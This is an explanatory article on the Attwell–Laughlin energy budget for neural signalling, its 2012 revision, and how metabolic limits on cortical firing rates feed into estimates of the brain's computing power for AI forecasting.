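# The Attwell–Laughlin Energy Budget and Estimates of the Brain's Computing Power

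## What did Attwell and Laughlin calculate?

The Attwell–Laughlin energy budget estimates how grey matter in the rodent brain divides its energy among the processes neurons use to signal. The neuroscientists David Attwell and Simon Laughlin published it in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001). They used published anatomy and electrical recordings to calculate how many ions cross a neuron's membrane and how much energy the cell uses to pump them back, then scaled the result up to a gram of tissue. Action potentials accounted for 47% of the signalling energy, the effects of the transmitter glutamate on receiving cells for 34%, resting potentials for 13% and the recycling of glutamate for 3%.

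These figures later became part of a debate about how much computing power would match a human brain. Carlsmith reviewed the evidence in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy wanted to know when AI systems might be able to do the tasks humans do. Carlsmith considered four methods of estimating the computing power needed, and in a shorter summary for Open Philanthropy he judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) is enough. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast of AI, also from 2020, draws on his estimates.

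Many estimates of the brain's computing power start from the number of spikes that reach synapses each second. Nobody can record from every neuron in a human cortex to count them, but researchers can calculate an upper limit on the average firing rate from the brain's fixed energy supply and the energy each spike uses. AI Impacts, a research group that works on AI forecasting, has estimated firing rates this way, relying on Peter Lennie's *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003). *The Cost of Cortical Computation* scales Attwell and Laughlin's energy figures up to human neurons and arrives at a low limit on human firing rates.

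### Neurons, ATP and FLOP/s

A neuron receives signals on branching extensions called dendrites and sends them along a thin fibre, the axon. When the cell is quiet, the voltage inside its membrane is about 70 millivolts below the voltage outside, a difference called the resting potential. Sodium ions are more concentrated outside the cell, and potassium ions inside. In an action potential, or spike, channels in the membrane open, sodium rushes in and the voltage rises by roughly 100 millivolts; potassium then flows out and brings it back down. The spike travels along the axon to its terminals, or boutons, where the neuron meets other neurons at synapses. There it may trigger the release of a vesicle, a small packet of transmitter. At most synapses in the cortex the transmitter is glutamate, which opens channels that let sodium into the receiving cell.

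All these ions flow from high concentration to low, and the cell uses energy afterwards to restore the concentrations. The sodium–potassium pump, a protein in the membrane, does most of the restoring. In each cycle it moves three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in, and uses one molecule of ATP, which carries usable energy in cells. Splitting one ATP releases about 25 kT (kT is the typical thermal energy of a molecule at temperature T), or roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

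Attwell and Laughlin estimated the pump's ATP use by counting the sodium ions that enter the cell and dividing by three, because the pump removes three sodium ions for each ATP it uses. Remme, Rinzel and Schreiber (2018), in *Function and energy consumption constrain neuronal biophysics in a canonical computation*, call this method "ion-counting" and apply it to a model of a cell in the auditory brainstem. In that model, a mean sodium current of about 3 nanoamperes corresponds to 6.2 × 10⁹ ATP per second.

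Computing power is measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is an addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers in a computer. Converting an energy budget's ATP figures into FLOP/s requires an added assumption about how many operations it takes to reproduce the arrival of one spike at one synapse.

### The cost of an action potential

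The energy a spike uses depends on how much membrane it has to charge. BioNumbers, a Harvard database, quotes figures from Attwell and Laughlin's paper. According to its entry *Distance action potentials propagate in rodent cortex*, the average spike there travels through 4 centimetres of axon. An axon that long and 0.3 micrometres thick (the average diameter in Lennie's tables) has a surface area of about 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ square centimetres. At the standard capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre, changing its voltage by 100 millivolts takes 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹ coulombs, or about 2.4 × 10⁸ sodium ions. BioNumbers quotes Attwell and Laughlin's minimum for the whole neuron, including the cell body and dendrites, as 2.88 × 10⁸ ions, so the axon accounts for most of the energy a spike uses.

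In a real spike, the sodium and potassium currents overlap, so more sodium enters than the minimum. Some of it cancels outgoing potassium instead of changing the voltage, but the pump still has to remove it. Attwell and Laughlin used Alan Hodgkin's 1975 estimate, made for the squid giant axon, that the overlap raises sodium entry about fourfold. Quadrupling the minimum gives 11.5 × 10⁸ sodium ions. Removing them takes a third as many ATP molecules, 3.84 × 10⁸, which is the figure BioNumbers records for one action potential. The factor of four was not based on recordings from mammalian neurons, and Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) replaced it with a much smaller one in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*.

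### The cost of a synaptic release

Synapses use the rest of the energy that a spike requires. Attwell and Laughlin calculated the energy used per vesicle of glutamate, most of which goes to reversing the current in the receiving cell. They calculated this current from the number of channels that one vesicle activates, the channels' conductance, how long they stay open and their reversal potential (the voltage at which the current through them would stop). Reversing the flow takes about 137,000 ATP molecules, according to the figure BioNumbers quotes. Lennie used a charge of 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ coulombs per synaptic event, or about 420,000 ions, which agrees with that figure. He noted that other estimates of the charge are slightly higher.

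In the sending neuron, a spike lets about 12,000 calcium ions into the terminal for each vesicle released. An exchanger protein swaps each calcium ion for three sodium ions, which the pump then expels using one ATP, so BioNumbers lists 12,000 ATP for removing the calcium. Each vesicle also holds 4,000 glutamate molecules, and recycling each one uses 2.67 ATP, which BioNumbers rounds to a total of 11,000 ATP per vesicle.

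Two smaller items are closer to guesses. G protein–coupled glutamate receptors work through chemical messengers inside the cell. Attwell and Laughlin call their energy use "more difficult to predict" and, in the passage that BioNumbers reproduces, estimate it at perhaps 3,000 ATP. Merging the vesicle with the membrane and retrieving it takes about 400 ATP more, a figure that BioNumbers shows was calculated by assuming one ATP for each of the roughly 400 protein molecules involved.

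BioNumbers lists the total as 1.64 × 10⁵ ATP per vesicle, slightly more than the sum of the rounded parts. The current in the receiving cell accounts for more than four-fifths of it.

A neuron in rodent neocortex has about 8,000 boutons that can release glutamate when a spike arrives, according to a count that BioNumbers takes from the anatomists Valentino Braitenberg and Almut Schüz. The budget assigns 3.28 × 10⁸ ATP per spike to synapses. Dividing this by the ATP used per vesicle gives 2,000 vesicles, or a release probability of one in four. Lennie assumed one in two for human neurons and thought even this was conservative, because experimenters had found failure rates below 20% at low firing rates and near body temperature. With a probability of one in two, the synapses in the rodent budget would use twice as much energy per spike, about 6.6 × 10⁸ ATP, which is far more than the action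 potential uses.

### The cost of staying at rest

A silent neuron also uses energy, because it must pump out the sodium that constantly leaks in. Attwell and Laughlin assumed a cell with an input resistance of 200 megaohms, or a total conductance of 5 nanosiemens, and a resting potential of −70 millivolts. Sodium would stop flowing at +50 millivolts and potassium at −100, so 120 millivolts drive sodium in and 30 drive potassium out. For the cell to hold steady, three sodium ions must leak in for every two potassium ions that leak out, since the pump returns them in that ratio. These conditions give a sodium conductance of about 1.36 nanosiemens and a sodium leak of 0.16 nanoamperes, or 10⁹ ions per second. The pump uses one ATP for every three sodium ions, so the cell needs 3.4 × 10⁸ ATP per second, in line with the 3.42 × 10⁸ listed in BioNumbers.

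The energy a neuron uses to maintain its resting potential is inversely proportional to its input resistance, so halving the resistance would double the energy use. Lennie scaled up these figures to estimate resting energy use, but warned that his estimates might be too low because they assumed a higher resistance than experiments had generally found. Glia, the brain's supporting cells, also maintain resting potentials, which adds about 1.0 × 10⁸ ATP per second for each neuron.

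### The sum for one neuron

One spike with its synaptic effects costs 3.84 × 10⁸ + 3.28 × 10⁸ ATP, or about 7.1 × 10⁸. BioNumbers' *ATP usage on signaling in rodents* shows how the paper continues from there, with an average of 4 spikes per second:

4 × (3.84 × 10⁸ + 3.28 × 10⁸) = 2.85 × 10⁹ ATP per second

Adding the energy used to maintain resting potentials brings the total to 3.29 × 10⁹ ATP molecules per second for each neuron, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts. Each process's published share is its ATP use divided by this total.

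| Process | ATP per spike | ATP per second at 4 spikes per second | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action potential | 3.84 × 10⁸ | 1.54 × 10⁹ | 47% |
| Postsynaptic effects of glutamate | 2.8 × 10⁸ | 1.12 × 10⁹ | 34% |
| Presynaptic calcium entry | 0.24 × 10⁸ | 0.10 × 10⁹ | 3% |
| Glutamate recycling | 0.22 × 10⁸ | 0.09 × 10⁹ | 3% |
| Resting potentials, neurons and glia | none | 0.44 × 10⁹ | 13% |
| Total | 7.1 × 10⁸ | 3.29 × 10⁹ | 100% |

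The postsynaptic row combines the ATP used for channel currents and for G protein–coupled receptors, a total of 140,000 ATP for each of 2,000 vesicles. The four shares in the paper's abstract add up to only 97% because the abstract leaves out presynaptic calcium.

These are shares of signalling energy. In BioNumbers' *Distribution of signaling-related ATP usage among different cellular mechanisms*, 100% is the 3.29 × 10⁹ ATP of the sum above, which excludes housekeeping energy used for such things as making proteins and lipids. The shares apply only at 4 spikes per second. At 1.5 spikes per second, the same ATP use per spike and at rest gives action potentials 38% and resting potentials 29%.

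### From one neuron to a gram of cortex

A cubic centimetre of rodent neocortex weighs about a gram and contains 9.2 × 10⁷ neurons. At 3.29 × 10⁹ ATP molecules per neuron per second, that gram uses 1.8 × 10¹⁹ molecules per minute, which is the 30 micromoles per gram per minute given in BioNumbers' *Specific energy usage in neocortex*. Physiologists had measured a total of 33 to 50 micromoles in living neocortex, compared with 21 for the whole brain, according to BioNumbers' *Brain energy usage*.

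The sum built from channel counts and axon lengths thus came out just below the tissue's measured energy use. It should be lower, because it covers only signalling, while the measured use also includes housekeeping. Howarth and colleagues attribute to the 2001 paper an estimate that housekeeping takes 25% of the energy used in rodent grey matter. If signalling takes the other 75%, total use is 40 micromoles, near the middle of the measured range. Older studies of the whole brain had put housekeeping at about 50%, which would imply a total of 60 micromoles, more than anyone had measured in neocortex.

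The agreement is weaker support than it looks, partly because Attwell and Laughlin had some choice in the firing rate. BioNumbers' *Mean action potential firing rates of cortical neurons in freely moving rats* reports that individual cells fired between 0.15 and 16 times a second, with averages for different areas and studies ranging from 1.5 to 4. Attwell and Laughlin used 4. At 1.5 spikes per second, their calculation gives only about 14 micromoles per gram per minute, and housekeeping would have to account for more than half of the tissue's energy use. The comparison also tests only the total, so an overestimate of the energy used by spikes could cancel out an underestimate for synapses.

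### Measured and assumed inputs

The anatomy is the most reliable part of the budget. Axon length, the number of boutons and the density of neurons all come from Braitenberg and Schüz's measurements of rodent cortex. The pump's ratio of three sodium ions to one ATP is standard biochemistry. Other inputs were measured elsewhere, such as the calcium figure, which Helmchen, Borst and Sakmann recorded in 1997 at calyx synapses in the rat. These terminals in the auditory brainstem are unusually large, and a small cortical bouton may differ, but the difference would hardly change the total because calcium accounts for 3% of it.

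The squid factor is another borrowed measurement, and it multiplies the largest item in the budget. The firing rate multiplies everything except the resting potentials. An error in either changes both the total and each item's share of it.

Attwell and Laughlin also made two simplifying assumptions. The first was that every cortical neuron releases glutamate, which Howarth and colleagues defend because about 90% of cortical cells and synapses do so. The second was that only sodium charges the dendrites. If calcium charged them instead, the minimum ion entry for a spike would rise by 6.8%. Neither assumption could change the result as much as the overlap factor, the release probability or the firing rate.

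### Firing rates and sparse coding

About 87% of the estimated signalling energy depends on spikes, so energy use rises substantially with firing rate. *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* estimates that one extra spike per second in every cortical neuron would increase oxygen consumption by 145 millilitres per 100 grams of grey matter per hour. This corresponds to about 6.5 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, so a rise from 4 to 5 spikes per second would increase the signalling budget by more than a fifth. Attwell and Laughlin inferred that functional magnetic resonance imaging signals, which follow changes in blood flow and oxygen, probably reflect mainly synaptic currents and the propagation of spikes.

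They also argued that these energy demands favour neural codes in which few cells are active at once. In a simple example that uses the paper's energy figures and otherwise invented numbers, a group of neurons must represent 100 conditions, each with a different pattern of active cells. With one dedicated neuron per condition, the group needs 100 neurons, and the 99 that are idle at any moment still use energy to maintain their resting potentials. If each pattern has two active cells, 15 neurons are enough, because they form 105 pairs. With three active cells, 10 neurons are enough. If active cells fire 10 times a second and the others stay silent, the groups of 100, 15 and 10 neurons use about 5.1, 2.1 and 2.6 × 10¹⁰ ATP per second, respectively. The group of 15, with 13% of its neurons active, uses the least because the larger group needs more energy for idle neurons and the smaller one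 needs more for spikes.

Attwell and Laughlin predicted that at most 15% of neurons would be active simultaneously, which would save energy and allow "greater computing power from a fixed number of neurons". This figure describes the most energy-efficient code. A cortex with a larger active fraction would use more energy for each condition it represents, but the argument does not show that it is impossible. Finding a physical limit on activity also requires comparing the energy each spike uses with the brain's energy supply.

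## How have later measurements changed the budget?

Attwell and Laughlin calculated the energy of an action potential using a factor of four that came from squid. In 2009 two research groups measured the same factor in mammalian neurons and found values much closer to one. An action potential in the cortex therefore uses about a third of the energy they had calculated. The estimate for synapses did not change, so synapses replaced action potentials as the largest item in the budget.

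### Sodium entry in mammalian axons

In *Energy-efficient action potentials in hippocampal mossy fibers*, Alle, Roth and Geiger (2009) studied thin axons in the rat hippocampus that lack myelin, the fatty sheath around many other axons. They recorded the voltage of a spike in the axon, then removed a patch of membrane, replayed the same voltage across it and measured the sodium and potassium currents separately. Total sodium entry was only 1.3 times the theoretical minimum. In Roth and Alle's *Action potential reconstitution from measured current waveforms (Alle et al. 2009)*, a computer model reproduces the spike from the measured currents.

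These fibres save energy because their sodium current dies away quickly and their potassium current starts late, so little sodium enters while potassium is leaving. The neuroscientist Michael Häusser, quoted in The Scientist's *Neurons don't waste energy*, compared a large overlap between the two currents to "hitting the gas and the brake at the same time".

The factor differs between cell types. Also in 2009, Brett Carter and Bruce Bean found a factor of 1.24 in pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. According to Howarth and colleagues, Carter and Bean also measured 1.6 in pyramidal cells of the hippocampus and 2 in Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellum. In *Complementary Tuning of Na+ and K+ Channel Gating* (2018), Hu, Roth and colleagues found 1.6 in the axons of fast-firing inhibitory neurons. Even with a factor of 2 for every cortical neuron,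 action potentials would use about 30% of signalling energy and synapses about 52%.

### The revised cortical budget

Howarth and colleagues recalculated the cortical budget in 2012, assuming that sodium entry during an action potential is 1.24 times the minimum and keeping the average rate of 4 spikes per second. Multiplying the minimum of 2.88 × 10⁸ sodium ions by 1.24 and dividing by three gives 1.19 × 10⁸ ATP for an action potential, down from 3.84 × 10⁸. Synapses still use 3.28 × 10⁸, so a spike with its synaptic effects needs about 4.5 × 10⁸ ATP instead of 7.1 × 10⁸. The energy used for signalling in a gram of cortex falls by 32%, from 30 to 20.4 micromoles of ATP per minute.

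The table shows both budgets as shares of signalling energy, with approximate amounts in micromoles of ATP per gram per minute.

| Process | 2001 share | 2012 share | 2001 amount | 2012 amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action potentials | 47% | 21% | 14 | 4 |
| Postsynaptic effects of glutamate | 34% | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Presynaptic calcium entry and vesicle cycling | 3% | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Glutamate recycling | 3% | 4% | 1 | 1 |
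| Resting potentials | 13% | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 30 | 20 |

Howarth and colleagues also published a version that includes housekeeping: 15% for resting potentials, 16% for action potentials, 44% for synaptic processes and 25% for housekeeping. These percentages are not comparable with those in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, which leave housekeeping out. Comparing them directly makes the share for action potentials appear to fall from 47% to 16%, which exaggerates the drop, and hides most of the rise in the synaptic share of signalling energy, from 40% to 59%.

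In *Synapses*, a review of energy use at synapses, Faria-Pereira and Morais (2022) present the two sets of percentages one after the other without converting them. They also attribute the lower energy use per spike to myelinated axons, although Alle and colleagues measured it in axons without myelin.

The revised total fits the measured energy use of the cortex less well than the 2001 total did. If housekeeping uses 25% of the energy, the revised total is 27.2 micromoles per gram per minute, below the measured range of 33 to 50. Howarth and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that housekeeping uses more than 25%. To account for the whole difference, it would have to use between 38% and 59%.

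A higher release probability could also close the gap. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* suggests that early budgets ranked action potentials above synapses because they assumed too low a probability. Raising it from one in four to Lennie's one in two would bring the 2012 signalling total to about 32 micromoles, slightly more than the 2001 total. The lower estimate of the energy used by action potentials is well supported, but the total energy used per spike, including its synaptic effects, remains very uncertain.

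### The cerebellum and white matter

The cortical shares do not apply to the whole brain. Howarth and colleagues published a budget for the cerebellar cortex in 2010 and revised it in 2012 with the new spike costs, which reduced estimated signalling energy from 16.5 to 12.8 micromoles per gram per minute. Resting potentials use 54% of the revised total, postsynaptic receptors 22% and action potentials 17%.

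The high resting share comes from the tiny granule cells. Each uses 1.32 × 10⁸ ATP per second, compared with 8.19 × 10⁹ for a Purkinje cell, but there are 274 granule cells for every Purkinje cell, and the granule cells together use 67% of the signalling energy. A granule cell uses most of its energy to keep its axon, which is about 4.5 millimetres long, at its resting potential.

This result is sensitive to how leaky the axon is. If its membrane leaked as much as the cell body's, the cerebellar total would be 44.9 micromoles, more than twice the measured 20.5, so Howarth and colleagues rejected that assumption. The spike factor matters much less. They used 1.04 for granule cells, from a computer model that other researchers had adapted from turtle data. Using 1.6 instead raises the total only to 13.3.

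White matter makes up about half of the human brain and consists largely of axons that connect distant regions. Faria-Pereira and Morais describe an energy budget for white matter based on the rat optic nerve and corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain. In that budget, white matter uses about a third as much energy as grey matter. Most of this energy goes to resting potentials and housekeeping, and very little goes to its few synapses.

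Myelin reduces the charge that a spike needs, but oligodendrocytes, the glial cells that make it, must maintain their own resting potentials. In the same white-matter budget, maintaining these potentials usually uses more energy than the myelin saves. The budget's housekeeping figure is an assumption carried over from grey matter. *Current Insights Into Oligodendrocyte Metabolism* gives a still higher estimate for non-signalling work, 82.3% of white-matter energy.

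### Why the housekeeping share is uncertain

Earlier estimates put housekeeping at 25 to 50% of total energy use. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, attribute this uncertainty to a shortage of experiments on the individual processes. Estimates for the turnover of actin, a protein whose filaments help give a cell its shape, ranged from under 1% of brain energy to half of all energy used in cultured neurons. Estimates for lipid metabolism ranged from about 2% to 25%.

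Engl and colleagues measured how much oxygen these processes use in slices of hippocampus from ten-day-old rats. They blocked one process at a time with a drug, recorded oxygen levels at several depths with a fine electrode and calculated how much less oxygen the slice used. Blocking actin turnover reduced oxygen use by 25%, and blocking the turnover of microtubules, the cell's other main protein scaffold, reduced it by 22%. Blocking lipid and protein synthesis together reduced it by 18%. They attributed nearly all of that reduction to lipid synthesis because blocking protein synthesis alone had no detectable effect.

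These percentages are too high for a living adult brain. Spontaneous signalling in the slices used too little oxygen to detect, so housekeeping took a larger share than it would in an active brain, and the young animals' brains were still developing. The measurements also add up to 115% of total oxygen use when they include the sodium–potassium pump, which accounted for 50% in a separate test without calcium. Engl and colleagues suggest that the missing calcium and noise in the oxygen readings may explain the excess.

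For the living brain, they cite experiments in which about 45% of baseline energy use remained after researchers blocked the pump. If housekeeping takes 45%, the 2012 signalling figure implies a total of 37 micromoles per gram per minute, well inside the measured range for cortex. The 2001 figure implies 55, which is above that range. A large housekeeping share therefore agrees better with the newer spike costs. However, *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* cites a much lower estimate, in which housekeeping uses about a quarter as much energy as signalling, or 20% of the total.

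### Do the budgets undercount astrocytes?

Astrocytes, glial cells that surround synapses and take up glutamate and potassium, account for little of the energy in the cortical budgets. In the 2012 version, maintaining the resting potentials of all glia uses less than 5% of signalling energy, and glutamate recycling, which takes place partly in astrocytes, uses another 4%. *Dysregulation of Astrocyte Ion Homeostasis and Its Relevance for Stroke-Induced Brain Damage* gives a similar estimate of 5 to 10% for astrocytes. However, isotope studies, which trace labelled fuel molecules through different cell types, attribute 20 to 25% of the brain's oxidative metabolism to astrocytes.

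Some of the difference may arise because the isotope figure includes the energy astrocytes use for housekeeping, whereas the budgets include only the energy they use for their part in signalling.

*Astrocytic and neuronal accumulation of elevated extracellular K+* (Hertz, Xu et al., 2013) argues that astrocytes also do signalling work that is largely missing from the budgets. A spike releases potassium into the narrow space outside the neuron. In this account, astrocytes use their own ATP to pump in much of that potassium, and later release it through channels so that neurons can pump it back. The same ion is then pumped twice, but the ion-counting method includes only the neuron's pump.

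Hertz and colleagues support this with experiments on brain tissue. In hippocampal slices, a drug that inhibits the sodium–potassium pump greatly slowed the removal of potassium, while a dose of barium that blocks potassium channels did not affect the rate. In the optic nerve, potassium levels recovered in a fast phase, which the experimenters attributed to glia, and a slow phase, which they attributed to axons. Hertz and colleagues suggest that the work of astrocytes could help explain why the 2012 total falls short of measured energy use, a gap that Howarth and colleagues had attributed mainly to housekeeping.

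The pump moves two potassium ions into the cell per ATP, which gives a rough upper limit on this missing energy use. A cortical spike releases about as many potassium ions as it lets in sodium ions, or 3.6 × 10⁸ in the 2012 budget. Astrocytes would need 1.8 × 10⁸ ATP to take up all of this potassium. That would raise the energy per spike from 4.5 to 6.3 × 10⁸ ATP, which is not far below the 2001 figure. If astrocytes took up only half of the potassium, their share of signalling energy would be about 21%. Potassium uptake could therefore account for most of the disagreement with the isotope studies, but this calculation does not show how much potassium astrocytes take up.

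### The energy used by vesicles

The cortical budgets may also underestimate the energy needed to keep vesicles ready for release. They count the energy for retrieving a vesicle and recycling its glutamate only when the vesicle releases its contents. A vesicle must be acidic inside to fill with transmitter, and a proton pump uses ATP to keep it acidic. Faria-Pereira and Morais report an estimate from rat hippocampal neurons that re-acidifying vesicles uses about 44% of a resting terminal's energy, more than any other process there.

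The effect on the whole budget is probably modest, because presynaptic processes and glutamate recycling together use only about 9% of signalling energy. If vesicle re-acidification took 44% of a presynaptic total enlarged to include it, it would add about 1.4 micromoles per gram per minute, or 7% of the 2012 signalling energy. This estimate is rough because it applies a figure for resting terminals to active ones. Faria-Pereira and Morais note that researchers have not established how much energy each of these processes uses in a stimulated terminal.

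### Which version researchers use now

In *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficience*, Tonielli, Lupo and colleagues (2026) used the 2012 budget to estimate the energy use of a simulated network of spiking neurons that learns images and then goes through a sleep-like phase. They assigned 40% of the energy to housekeeping and resting potentials, 16% to action potentials and 44% to synaptic transmission, at a reference rate of 4 spikes per second. With these shares, they calculated that the sleep-like phase reduced the network's power use by about 18%.

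The finding about mossy fibres is also still current. The conference abstract *Exploring energy-efficiency of axonal spikes using models of hippocampal mossy fiber* (Kamiya, 2026) contrasts the small overlap of sodium and potassium currents in these fibres with the large overlap in squid.

Researchers do not always report the budget accurately. Tonielli and colleagues credit Howarth and colleagues with a division of about 75% for neurons and 25% for glia. In Howarth and colleagues' 2012 paper, that split is between signalling and housekeeping in the cortex, and between excitatory and inhibitory neurons in the cerebellum. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* (Larios, Sullere and Gu, 2025) states that resting potentials and vesicle cycling take 70 to 80% of the brain's energy. In the 2012 cortical budget, resting potentials and all synaptic processes together take only 59%.

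Tonielli and colleagues' percentages also depend on the assumption that housekeeping takes 25% of the cortex's total energy. If it takes 45%, action potentials use about 12% of the total and synaptic processes about 32%.

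## How does the energy budget limit firing rates and FLOP/s estimates?

If the cortex has a fixed energy supply, its neurons can fire only as often as the energy left over from other processes allows:

affordable firing rate = energy left for spikes per second ÷ (number of neurons × energy per spike)

The energy per spike includes the spike's synaptic effects. Published estimates based on this formula range from 0.16 to 9.6 spikes per second for the human cortex. They use similar neuron counts, so nearly all of the difference comes from the energy figures.

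### Lennie's estimate for the human cortex

Lennie started from brain scans showing that resting human cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. At 30 ATP per glucose molecule, that is 12 micromoles of ATP. He assumed the cortex was a sheet of 190,000 square millimetres, 2.5 millimetres thick. Such a sheet would weigh 475 grams and use 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules per minute.

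Most of this energy is not available for spikes. Drugs that block the sodium–potassium pump reduce the brain's energy use by about half, so Lennie assigned the other half to processes that do not involve the pump. Of the remaining 1.7 × 10²¹ ATP molecules, resting potentials in neurons and glia use 1.3 × 10²¹. Everything associated with spikes uses about 13% of the total.

He calculated the energy per spike by scaling up Attwell and Laughlin's rodent figures. A human cortical neuron has about 17,500 synapses and 100 millimetres of axon within the cortex, 2.5 times the rodent length. Postsynaptic currents then use 1.2 × 10⁹ ATP per spike, propagation 9.2 × 10⁸, and transmitter release and recycling 2.1 × 10⁸. Lennie gives the total as 2.4 × 10⁹, or 3.3 times the figure for a rat. With 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons, the formula gives:

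(0.13 × 3.4 × 10²¹ ÷ 60) ÷ (1.9 × 10¹⁰ × 2.4 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second

To estimate the firing rate, Lennie divided by 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP per spike. This is lower than his full figure for the energy per spike, and the difference matches the energy for transmitter release and recycling. He left that energy out of both the numerator and the denominator, so the estimated rate is the same. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) treats the difference as a small error.

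An average of 0.16 spikes per second is very low for cells that can fire 100 times a second. If a strong signal is 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, the energy supply can support such a signal in only one cortical neuron in 312 at any moment, and only if all the others are silent. By Lennie's figures, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would require more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

### How firm is the figure of 0.16?

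The energy for spikes is what remains after subtracting two much larger amounts, so a modest error in either greatly changes the result. Published values for the pump's share of energy use range from 40% to 60%. At 40%, Lennie's estimate of the sustainable firing rate falls to 0.02 spikes per second, and at 60% it rises to 0.30. Raising glucose use to the highest published value, 0.60 micromoles, gives 0.51. Synaptic reliability matters less, since the rate is 0.12 if synapses fail to release transmitter 20% of the time and 0.24 if they fail 80% of the time.

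Lennie also combined several assumptions that reduce the energy each spike uses or increase the energy available. He assumed that only a quarter of synapses release transmitter, a quarter of axons have myelin, axons and dendrites are 25% thicker, glucose use is higher, at 0.50 micromoles, and the pump gets 60% of the energy. Together, these assumptions gave a rate of 0.94 spikes per second.

Lennie's calculation predates the discovery that mammalian spikes need much less sodium than squid spikes. Replacing the squid factor of four with the 1.24 that Howarth and colleagues used reduces the energy for propagation by more than two-thirds. The firing rate that the energy budget allows rises only to about 0.22 spikes per second, because synapses account for most of the energy per spike. The same change raises the rate in the low-energy case from 0.94 to roughly 1.5. Lennie's central estimate therefore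 remains low, but 0.94 is no longer a generous upper figure.

### From firing rates to FLOP/s

Many earlier estimates of the brain's computing power assumed much higher firing rates. Ralph Merkle used about 10 spikes per second in 1989, and Nick Bostrom used about 100 in 1998. Carlsmith thought 100 was too high, noting that recordings from living brains usually show 0.01 to 10 spikes per second and that the experts he consulted tended to use 1 to 10. AI Impacts had combined several kinds of evidence to estimate 0.1 to 2. Carlsmith found that range reasonable and gave most weight to the metabolic estimates. He chose 0.1 to 1, partly because Lennie had treated 0.94 as an overestimate.

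Carlsmith then multiplied the average firing rate by the number of synapses in the brain, which he put at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, to get 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second. In the simplest model of a synapse, an arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by a fixed amount, the synaptic weight. A computer can reproduce that with a single addition, so his basic estimate for synaptic transmission is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

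Carlsmith lists Attwell and Laughlin's 2001 paper among his sources, but he cites Lennie for this step. The rodent budget therefore affects the FLOP/s estimate indirectly, through the energy costs that Lennie scaled up.

The firing rate affects the FLOP/s estimate only if the computer does no work for synapses that receive no spikes, which Carlsmith calls the "sparse FLOPs assumption". Some brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, they need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second however rarely the neurons fire, so an energy limit on spikes would not reduce that number. Carlsmith regards the wasted updates as an engineering problem that some new chips are designed to solve, not as something the brain's tasks require.

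Carlsmith also treats the number of synapses and the firing rate as independent in his range, although he notes that the energy supply might rule out some combinations. Lennie's figures imply that the cortex has 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which would receive a total of about 5 × 10¹³ spikes per second at his central firing rate and 3 × 10¹⁴ at a rate of 0.94 spikes per second. The top of Carlsmith's range is 10¹⁵. If one in four of those spikes released a vesicle, and each release used 1.64 × 10⁵ ATP, the rodent figure, the synapses would use 4.1 × 10¹⁹ ATP per second. That is about 70% of Lennie's estimate of the cortex's total energy use, and it does not include the energy needed for action potentials or resting potentials.

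### Why another estimate is sixty times higher

*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (Georgiev, Kolev and colleagues, 2020) applied the same formula to the human cortex and obtained 9.6 spikes per second. Carlsmith considered a rate near 10 possible only if Lennie was wrong by one or two orders of magnitude. He said such a rate would raise the high end of his own estimates tenfold. The table compares the two calculations, with energy in ATP per second.

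| Quantity | Lennie | Georgiev and colleagues | Effect on rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy use of cortex | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ | 6.9 × 10¹⁹ | |
| Share set aside for non-pump processes | 50% | 0% | |
| Resting potentials, neurons and glia | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | |
| Energy left for spikes | 6.5 × 10¹⁸ | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ | × 8.8 |
| ATP per spike | 2.2 × 10⁹ | 3.6 × 10⁸ | × 6.1 |
| Number of neurons | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | × 1.2 |
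| Affordable spikes per second | 0.16 | 9.6 | × 62 |

The two totals are close. The largest factor is the energy left for spikes, mainly because Georgiev and colleagues deduct nothing for housekeeping. They assume that all the energy from glucose goes to spiking and the processes that support it, so their result is, as they say, a maximum. They also use the rodent figure for the energy a neuron needs to maintain its resting potential, whereas Lennie multiplied that figure by about 2.5 because human neurons have more membrane. If half the energy goes to housekeeping and the rest of their calculation stays the same, the maximum firing rate falls from 9.6 to 3.8.

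Their lower estimate of the energy used per spike depends heavily on myelin. They assume that only 1.8% of the axon's membrane is exposed, at the gaps in the myelin, and that the rest takes in no sodium. Without myelin, their average axon would use about 2.0 × 10⁹ ATP per spike, more than five times their total for a spike and its synaptic effects.

Lennie had also considered myelin, and found a much smaller saving. A computer model by Michael Häusser and Arnd Roth indicated that a myelinated axon would still use 76% as much energy as a bare one. Even if every axon within the cortex were myelinated, Lennie's estimated firing rate would rise only to 0.18 spikes per second. He noted that nobody knew how many of these axons are myelinated. The assumption that 98% of the membrane uses no energy probably overstates the saving, since the membrane under the myelin still needs some charge.

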